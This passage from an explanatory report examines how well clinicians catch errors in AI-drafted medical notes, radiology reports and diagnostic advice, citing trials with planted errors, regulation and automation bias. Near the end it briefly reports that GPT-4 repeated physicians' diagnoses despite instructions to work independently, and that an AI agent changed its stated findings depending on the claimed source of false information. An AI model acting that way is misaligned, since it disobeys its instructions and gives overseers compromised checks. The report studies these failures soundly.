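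However, there are good reasons to delete recordings. A consultation can include details of an affair, an abusive partner or a relative's illness. In Healthwatch England's poll, 23% of people said they would be comfortable with a scribe in a conversation about domestic abuse, compared with 48% for a routine health check. Some patients might say less to their doctor if they knew the hospital would keep the audio, and their notes would then be less complete.

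Keeping the transcript and deleting the audio is a partial solution. An auditor with the transcript would see that the clinician had withdrawn the thumb spica. But if the speech recognition had written "cetirizine" for "Cetraben", the transcript and the note would agree, and the auditor would miss the error.

A hospital could instead ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few months. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, about 1,800 recorded visits would produce around 96 such drafts, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The 31 physicians there produced more than four times that many notes in two months, so there would be enough visits to sample. But someone would have to listen to hundreds of hours of conversation or trust software to select the passages worth hearing.

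### Errors that patients found

Patients are present at the visit, and some can read their notes online or receive a letter afterwards. Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts from the public, several of which described errors that the patient had noticed and the clinician had missed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four cases that the *Guardian* had reported.

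- A woman read that her scan showed demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The result had been "null demyelination".
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

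The woman in the first case works in healthcare, and the hospital corrected the record after she questioned it. A patient who had never heard of demyelination might have believed the letter. People chose to send in these accounts, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. But they show that errors got through despite the signature, and that a patient can be a useful second reviewer, especially for noticing when part of her own story is missing.

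Patients can check a note more easily if they know that software wrote it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though in many cases there probably was none. Overall, 81% wanted the clinician to tell them about the use of a scribe and ask for consent. The NHS's adoption of scribes was supported by 38% and opposed by 37%, and 69% said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text. Many people's trust in the software therefore depends on a human check, but nobody has measured how often that check works.

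### Regulation that relies on the signature

On 29 July 2026, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, stated in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* that software is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review and edit. Its maker therefore does not have to meet the safety requirements for devices. Software that suggests a diagnosis is a device, and so is a scribe that both files its own transcripts without review and orders tests.

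Whether a scribe counts as a medical device also depends on what its manufacturer claims. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises counts as one because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", though an identical product with more modest advertising would not. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that this could lead to different rules for similar technologies, and that it places the burden on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* were dismayed that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

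There is a case for the MHRA's approach, since a word processor is not a medical device either and strict requirements could delay software that gives doctors more time with patients. But the approach assumes that the clinician's review works. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA on the same day, told hospitals that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the text. It also told boards to consider automation bias, though they have little evidence for judging it without knowing what share of errors clinicians catch.

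Fox and colleagues report that NHS England also requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their notes. It has not prescribed a standard way of counting errors. In their study, changing only the counting method raised the share of faulty notes from 28% to 97%, so a hospital can't use these rates to compare suppliers unless they all count errors the same way.

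Australia makes a similar distinction. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that the country's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. None of the suppliers had registered their product as a device, and they relied on disclaimers instead. The MHRA has said that a general disclaimer is not enough if the maker's other material contains medical claims.

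British policy may still change. On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations for a new regulatory framework, and the government has promised to respond. According to reactions in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, the commission observed that professionals should not have to answer for risks they can't realistically manage. Those risks would seem to include an omission from a note when the physician has forgotten what was left out and the recording no longer exists. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, also announced in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it had begun investigating the use of scribes in hospitals.

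## Radiology reports drafted by a model

A radiologist editing a drafted report has the image on screen beside the text, so unlike the editor of a discharge summary, she doesn't need links back to a source. Radiology reports also record normal findings, so if a model overlooks fluid around a lung, its draft will often include the false statement "no pleural effusion" rather than leave the fluid unmentioned. She can check that statement against the image, but this requires looking at the right part and recognising what is there, which is most of the work of writing the report.

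### From the X-ray to the signed report

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe a model that drafts reports at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area. An image encoder turns the new X-ray and an earlier one of the same patient into numbers. A small language model then writes the report from those numbers and a short text prompt, which gives the type of X-ray, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. The name lets the model imitate that radiologist, and Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) advertises drafts in each radiologist's reporting style.

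The model drafts a report in about three seconds. The radiologist opens the X-ray in her usual software, chooses a template that contains the draft, corrects the text and signs. She can also ignore the draft and dictate her own report.

### Errors in drafts and in radiologists' own reports

Researchers at Google trained a model, Flamingo-CXR, to report on chest X-rays. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of a study later published in *Nature Medicine*, 16 radiologists in India evaluated the model's reports on 554 X-rays, 304 from a US hospital and 250 from hospitals in India. They also evaluated the original reports, without knowing which reports the model had written. Two radiologists evaluated each report.

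| Errors per report (clinically significant errors in brackets) | Model alone | Radiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| India, normal X-rays | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| India, abnormal X-rays | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| US, abnormal X-rays | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |

The model made fewer errors than the radiologists in India but about three times as many as the radiologists in the US. The US radiologists' reports were more detailed and followed templates less closely. The model reported no effusion when a mild one was present, put findings on the wrong side and miscounted pacemaker leads. The evaluators saw only the current X-ray, so they may have marked correct remarks about earlier X-rays as errors.

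Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of drafted reports and rated none as having a low risk of bias. They report that in the published version of one study, evaluators judged the AI reports equivalent or better in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in the other. In another study they reviewed, AI reports on chest X-rays missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports.

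A more recent model, MAIRA-X, also came close to radiologists. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 4.7% of its unedited reports contained a critical error, compared with 3.0% of the original reports, which radiologists wrote unaided. To match the radiologists, an editor would have to correct more than a third of the drafts with critical errors without introducing such errors into any others.

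Results for one model are a poor guide to another's. *AI and Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, cites a comparison in which the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67% across models, and the rate of invented findings ranged from 5% to 55%.

### What the radiologists' edits added

When Tanno's evaluators found an error in a draft, they wrote a replacement for the faulty passage. The researchers inserted these replacements and asked other radiologists to compare the corrected drafts with the original reports.

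| At least one of two radiologists found the AI-based report as good as the original or better | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|
| India | 63% | 80% |
| US | 54% | 66% |

Both rows cover only X-rays whose drafts an evaluator had changed, so the comparison is a fair test of the edits, which clearly helped. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the joint reports were better than the originals. If two people each chose between the reports by tossing a coin, at least one would pick the edited draft 75% of the time, and both would pick the original the other 25%. In the US cases, both radiologists preferred the original about a third of the time.

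Tanno and colleagues did not count the errors in the joint reports. They also couldn't calculate what share of the errors in the drafts was caught, because their list of the model's errors included only those the evaluators had noticed. Some edits also made the text less readable. For example, one replaced a whole sentence with the single word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

A smaller German experiment did measure the machine alone, people alone and the two together. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents and two medical students reported on 35 intensive-care chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart: once in their own words, once on a standard form and once on a form that software had already filled in. The researchers compared the participants' findings with the majority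 vote of six experts, scoring perfect agreement as 1.

| | Agreement with the experts | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 0.58 | 88 |
| Standard form | 0.60 | 37 |
| Form filled in by software | 0.71 | 25 |
| Software alone | 0.81 | – |

The software made the readers more accurate, but they would have done even better by accepting everything it proposed. As with the discharge notes in Seoul, the drafts were better than the editors' own work, and their edits made the drafts worse on average.

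None of the readers had finished specialist training, though, and the researchers had told them that the software was a "work in progress" that could make mistakes. The software had been trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital, and it graded a fixed list of findings instead of writing prose. Specialist readers, or X-rays with unusual findings, could have produced the opposite result.

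Drafts also helped junior radiologists in ordinary practice. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, their reports scored 4.36 for quality with drafts and 4.12 without. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital used it.

### Half a minute per X-ray at Northwestern

Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the model's drafts to report 11,980 X-rays. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number that the same radiologists had reported shortly before they first used the model. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no such change. The team has since tried drafts for CT scans, and Carey reports in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that efficiency rose by nearly a quarter across 52,230 studies.

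Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the X-ray reports, half of them from before the model, without knowing who had written them or whether a draft was involved. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the text. Radiologists also issued about as many later corrections with the model (17) as without it (16). Corrections are a weak test of quality, since they count only errors that somebody noticed afterwards. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive emergency reports, most often omissions, whereas Northwestern's radiologists corrected about one report in 700.

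The drafts were not assigned at random, so a radiologist could use one for a simple X-ray and dictate the report on a difficult one. That would make the drafts look faster and safer than they are. The reports written with and without drafts covered similar proportions of X-rays of the chest and other body parts, but one set may have had more hard cases.

The peer reviewers did not see any unedited drafts, so their ratings can't show what the radiologists' editing achieved. For half of the chest X-rays, the final report differed from the draft by at least 31 word changes per 100 words of draft, and for half of the other X-rays by at least 63, although the university describes the drafts as "95 percent complete". Many of those changes may have been stylistic.

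For one dangerous condition, pneumothorax, the study does show what would have happened without a radiologist. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. For 11 weeks, software searched the draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for any unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It sent no alerts, so that the researchers could compare its results with the radiologists' final reports.

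Those reports contained 33 such cases, and the software had flagged 24. In the other nine, the draft recorded no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain. The software also flagged 22 X-rays on which the final report recorded no pneumothorax at all. If the hospital had sent out the drafts unread, it would have missed about a quarter of the urgent cases and raised nearly as many false alarms as correct ones.

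But a radiologist's report can come too late. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department because the first doctor to read the X-ray missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert based on the draft would have been ready within about half a minute.

### Drafts with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft chest CT reports from the original reports, not from the images, and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 scans, sometimes starting from a draft and sometimes from the usual template, which describes a normal patient.

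Final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that could easily be chance. The median time was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with the template. About 15 drafts had at least one planted error each, and the 30 final reports written from drafts had about eight significant errors in total. If all the planted errors were serious enough to count as significant, the readers removed nearly half of them or more.

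A template that describes a normal patient is also a kind of draft, and a radiologist who forgets to change a line in it falsely reports that an organ is normal. A model that fills in the real findings may therefore prevent some omissions. The researchers' program highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, whether true or false, which drew attention to invented findings but not to missed ones.

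No published study of drafted reports appears to give separate catch rates for missed and invented findings. *RadMatch* (2026) comes fairly close to giving a rate for all errors combined. Four experienced radiologists checked reports for errors and logged an average of 4.2 in those with five to seven planted errors. If the logged errors were the planted ones, the catch rate was 60% to 84%. The radiologists raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of sound reports. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. Their only task was to look for errors, unlike a radiologist with a list of patients waiting.

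A test of software that marks suspicious areas on an image gives some idea of how the two kinds of error differ. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the test, which used 60 mammograms. The software missed the cancer in 14 of them. The median radiologist found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

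False findings from software mislead mainly inexperienced readers, at least on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans on which software had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

| Scans rated unremarkable | Without the software | With its false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 63.3% | 23.3% |
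| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

With three readers in each group, the pattern is only suggestive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which experience only partly protected radiologists from the software's errors. When the software suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists got right fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share that inexperienced radiologists got right fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

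### Looking at the image, and when

Every reader in these experiments had the image on the screen. Nobody seems to have tested the same drafts with and without the image, so we don't know how much it helps readers catch errors. The effect must be large for some errors, because a radiologist without the image could not tell a false "no pleural effusion" from a true one.

However, a radiologist may have the image in front of her and still not examine it. In the mammography test, eye tracking showed that radiologists were less likely to look at a cancer that the software had missed, and looked at it for less time. Having the source visible seems to help most when the draft makes a claim about a particular spot, because the reader can look there and reject a false mark, such as one on an artery. When the software misses a cancer, she has no mark to direct her to it.

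Khoobi and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. The filled-in form reduced eye movements over the X-ray by about half compared with writing in their own words, but the reduction compared with the standard form was not significant. Much of the effect may therefore come from having a form to follow. Radiologists may also check less as they get used to a model. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists approved a growing share of drafts without changes. If the drafts did not get better during the study, the radiologists were trusting them more.

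Reading the draft before the image probably makes this worse. Radiologists already know the problem from earlier reports. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a veterinary review, calls it "satisfaction of report" and repeats the advice to read earlier reports only after interpreting the new image. *Why we still miss breast cancers* also warns that a radiologist can fix on an earlier diagnosis and overlook evidence against it.

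People don't always defer to the first opinion, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first reading by either software or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from software. Radiologists may be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with software as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the software raised more false alarms.

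None of these studies compared radiologists who read a drafted report first with radiologists who looked at the image first. A hospital could easily run that test by hiding the draft until the radiologist has entered a few words about what she sees. This would reduce the time saved but probably not eliminate it, since she would still not have to dictate the whole report.

### Reports that no radiologist checks

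In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that fully automates reporting for chest X-rays it classifies as free of abnormalities. It leaves the rest to radiologists.

An autonomous system has to work out for itself which X-rays are normal, and the main danger is that it releases an abnormal one as normal, as happened with nine at Northwestern. Flamingo-CXR's low error rate on normal X-rays in India does not measure this danger, because Tanno and colleagues already knew that those X-rays were normal and there was nothing on them to miss. A system can reduce the danger by releasing only the X-rays it is most certain about, but this also reduces the work it saves.

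Suppose the software releases 200 of a hospital's next 1,000 X-rays, and one of the 200 shows a small tumor. A radiologist who checked all 200 would be looking for that single tumor, and people miss the most when what they are looking for is rare. She might also send a few healthy patients for unnecessary scans. Checking could still be worth it because a missed tumor can be fatal, but only a comparison of radiologists and the software on the same X-rays would show how many tumors radiologists find in the X-rays the software releases.

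It is also unsettled who is responsible for findings that AI misses. A radiologist quoted by RSNA said that there is no legal framework for assigning this responsibility. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest xray reporting* (2026) reports that speakers at a European congress expected a human to remain responsible. If no radiologist has seen the X-ray, it is unclear which human that should be.

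## Physicians given advice with planted errors

In most studies of drafted documents, it is hard to tell how much the draft misled the editor, because no comparable editor worked from a better draft. A trial can measure this by randomly giving some physicians faulty text and others sound text. Researchers have done this mainly with written advice about a diagnosis. Physicians have to check such advice much as they would check a discharge summary, although they don't sign it.

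### Three faulty recommendations out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could open a recommendation from GPT-4o and use their ordinary reference works. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The university described these errors in the trial's registry entry as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

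All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Nobody had to open the recommendations, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Faulty advice on three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

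After statistical adjustment, the faulty advice lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the share of correct diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6).

### What the score counts

Under the registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), each physician's score for a case depends on the three possible diagnoses they name, the findings they list for and against each, the diagnosis they pick as most likely and up to three next steps they propose. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used a scheme with the same parts, worth 19 points per case, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

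| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that count against them | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Suppose the advice blames acid reflux for a patient's chest pain when she is having a heart attack. A physician accepts this but lists a heart attack second, with good evidence for and against it. His reasoning score drops two points for the final diagnosis and perhaps two more for the next steps, so he still gets 15 out of 19, or 79%, for an answer that could kill the patient. The share of correct diagnoses is a better measure of the danger than the reasoning score.

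That share understates the effect, because both groups had sound advice on at least three cases. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the physicians correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

### When the physicians did better than the advice

Full automation would have got the three faulty cases wrong, so it could have got at most half of the six cases right. The physicians who received the same advice got 76.1% right, so human control prevented many errors. But physicians with sound advice still gave a wrong diagnosis in 9.5% of cases. The physicians introduced these errors, which matter more as the machine improves.

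If p is the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, the trial's figures imply

share of wrong diagnoses with a physician = 0.383 × p + 0.095 × (1 − p)

| Cases with wrong advice | Wrong diagnoses if everyone follows the advice | Wrong diagnoses if physicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 50% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% |

The two methods perform equally well when the advice is wrong in about 13% of cases. This rough estimate assumes that every planted error would have produced a wrong diagnosis, that the sound advice always contained the right one, and that physicians would behave the same way if errors were rare. They might well follow a reliable adviser more closely, which would reduce the errors they introduce but also the share of the adviser's errors they catch. Physicians who never opened the advice also affect both figures, since it could neither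 mislead nor help them.

### Mistakes they would have made anyway

The comparison group in Lahore received good advice rather than none. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided could therefore score worse in the group given faulty advice because he lacked the right answer. The trial would have needed a third group with no advice to separate this effect from the harm done by wrong advice.

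Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made this comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In some, an assistant from the company Medsys AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background and the doctor didn't see its suggestions. The researchers planted no errors, but examined the consultations in which the assistant got the diagnosis wrong by itself.

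Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it and in 38.8% when they couldn't. The display can therefore account for at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Some physicians who sent patients replies with planted errors may likewise have made the same mistake unaided.

The result also suggests that tests with planted errors can overstate how well doctors catch a model's mistakes. If a model tends to fail on cases that doctors also find hard, doctors will catch fewer of its own errors than of errors that researchers insert into easier cases. The consultations used deliberately difficult cases, though, so the model and the doctors may struggle with the same cases less often in an ordinary clinic.

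Overall, the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, though consultations with it took 10.7% longer. But the doctors working without it could not look anything up, which favored the assistant in the comparison. The researchers' affiliations also include Medsys AI.

It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate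 whether they believed a specialist or an AI had written them. Having a colleague write the advice would therefore not avoid the problem, although the colleague might make fewer or different mistakes.

### Does the physician make the machine less accurate?

The strongest challenge to human control comes from trials in which the model did better alone than physicians did with its help. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

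GPT-4 is long out of date, but the trial is still important because physicians had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did and gained almost nothing from it. If only the score mattered, leaving the physicians out would have been better.

The gap in diagnostic accuracy may be smaller than the gap in scores. Twelve of the 19 points are for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model can write a full list in seconds, but the physicians with GPT-4 spent a median of less than nine minutes on each case and may have left out things they knew.

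The physicians may not have known how to use the tool. Nine of the 25 who had GPT-4 had never used such a model or had used one only once, and nobody trained them. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with the same cases and scoring. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise each proposed diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

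| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with reference works only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The better tool removed most of the gap between the AI alone and the physicians using it, and the remaining difference could be chance. Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design, though their participants also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. The smaller gap is good evidence that poor use of GPT-4 explained much of the first result. It doesn't show that the physicians added anything, since they never scored higher than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar outcome in a trial of treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

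The other reply is that the cases were artificial. They came from real patients, but a doctor had already taken the history, examined the patient and written up the findings, so GPT-4 did not have to decide what to ask or notice that a patient looked ill. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without physicians. Everett and colleagues add that written cases may favour language models, which often learn from similar texts.

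Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot used before specialist consultations. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received PreA's help, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply copy it. But if PreA had no detectable effect on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, it can't have improved those decisions much either. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when PreA was wrong.

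### When a pair beats its better member

The same disagreement exists outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Pairs gained when the person was better alone and lost when the AI was. One experiment discussed in the paper found both outcomes with equally accurate AI.

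| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to reject a machine's suggestion. People identifying birds could often tell when a suggestion was wrong, whereas those judging hotel reviews had little basis for deciding and rejected too many correct answers. This would also explain why editing made the discharge notes in Seoul slightly less correct, since the drafts were better than the physicians' own notes.

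The type of task mattered too. Pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two results was statistically significant. A physician who gets a finished discharge summary mostly decides whether to accept each sentence, so her work may be closer to choosing than to creating, and the gain may not apply to it.

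A person can also have useful knowledge even when the machine is more accurate on average. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different errors and pooling their separate opinions offset some of them. That advantage shrinks if the physician reads the machine's answer first and adopts its mistakes.

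### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having physicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's brought no advantage in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored three points higher overall, though that difference could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is probably a real difference.

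But the AI was usually right in that trial, and the researchers planted no errors, so its influence mostly helped. Among physicians who decided first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The trial can't show whether deciding first protects physicians from bad advice, which is the reason for having them decide first.

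The order also affected GPT-4's answers. Physicians who went first pasted their own answers in with the case. Although GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently, it partly repeated the physicians' answers. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. A designer can prevent this by having the model answer before it receives the physician's view.

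*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows more clearly what happens when the advice is wrong. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across the 25% threshold the researchers used to judge whether an answer was right. Doing so corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

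The paper reports automation bias in 38 of all 560 assessments, or 7%. The experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make experts give up correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

For comparison, in the mammography experiment where radiologists saw the software's category while reading, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even very experienced readers by 37 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build their confidence in the software. The tasks and measures differ too much to attribute the difference in results to the order of answer and advice alone, but people plausibly defend an answer they have already written down, and may reject good advice for the same reason.

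Deciding first also takes more time. Everett and colleagues found an average difference of 57 seconds per case, which could be due to chance, but it rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds after they excluded participants who had not followed the procedure. For a drafted document, the delay could be longer or shorter, depending on whether the physician had to write a full summary or just note a few main points.

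### A traffic light beside the advice

In June 2026, the Lahore group posted a follow-up trial on medRxiv, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the physicians received advice with planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and half also got a prompt to check the advice.

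The prompt had two parts, according to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences. When a physician opened the advice, the top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a coloured signal rated the particular recommendation, based on the average of confidence ratings from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

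| Signal | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average rating of 85% would give red and 95% would give orange. Green required complete confidence from all three models, and even then the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen.

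Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can help physicians handle faulty advice better. The true gain could be small, though. The trial also did not test the two parts separately, so either could have produced most of the gain.

The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and faulty advice, so it is unknown whether the prompt lowered scores when the advice was sound. For example, a prompt that raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by five when it was right would produce an average gain of 7.5 points in this trial. In a hospital where one recommendation in 20 was wrong, the same prompt would lower the average score by almost four points. It might still be worth using if the wrong recommendations were the dangerous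 ones, but hospitals need separate figures for sound and faulty advice to judge this.

### Can a second model find the errors?

The coloured signal in the follow-up trial also tested how well models check advice, and planted errors were probably easier for them to catch than real ones. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that the researchers had altered, so it could flag a statement it would never have produced. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well give the wrong answer a high confidence rating. The other two models make the check more independent, but they could make the same mistake. Wrong advice could then get a green signal, which might be worse than no signal.

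A checker must also resist outside influence. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 not to repeat the physician's diagnoses, but it tended to do so anyway. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested whether an AI agent would stand by a finding it had already stated after receiving false information. Unlike the people in Gaube's experiment, the agent reacted differently depending on the supposed source. A second model that checks a draft should therefore see the patient's record first and not be told who wrote the draft.

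An accurate warning helps only if it changes what the physician does. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The Lahore signal may have worked better because it came from several models and had a clear alarm threshold, but no trial has compared it with a display of ChatGPT's own confidence.

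Highlighting the uncertain passages would show the physician where to look, which a single colour for the whole recommendation doesn't do. Apparently nobody has measured whether such highlighting helps physicians catch planted errors in written advice. The best evidence comes from the translators described earlier, who did not consistently work faster with highlights. UCSF has designed a related trial to test whether clinicians diagnose chest pain or breathlessness more accurately when a prediction comes with its range of uncertainty.

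The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of a system. An overall accuracy figure can do that, but it doesn't show which of the system's recommendations is wrong. A coloured signal is not much better for omissions, because a physician who sees red beside a discharge summary still has to work out which fact is missing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

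Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias), and reject its output.

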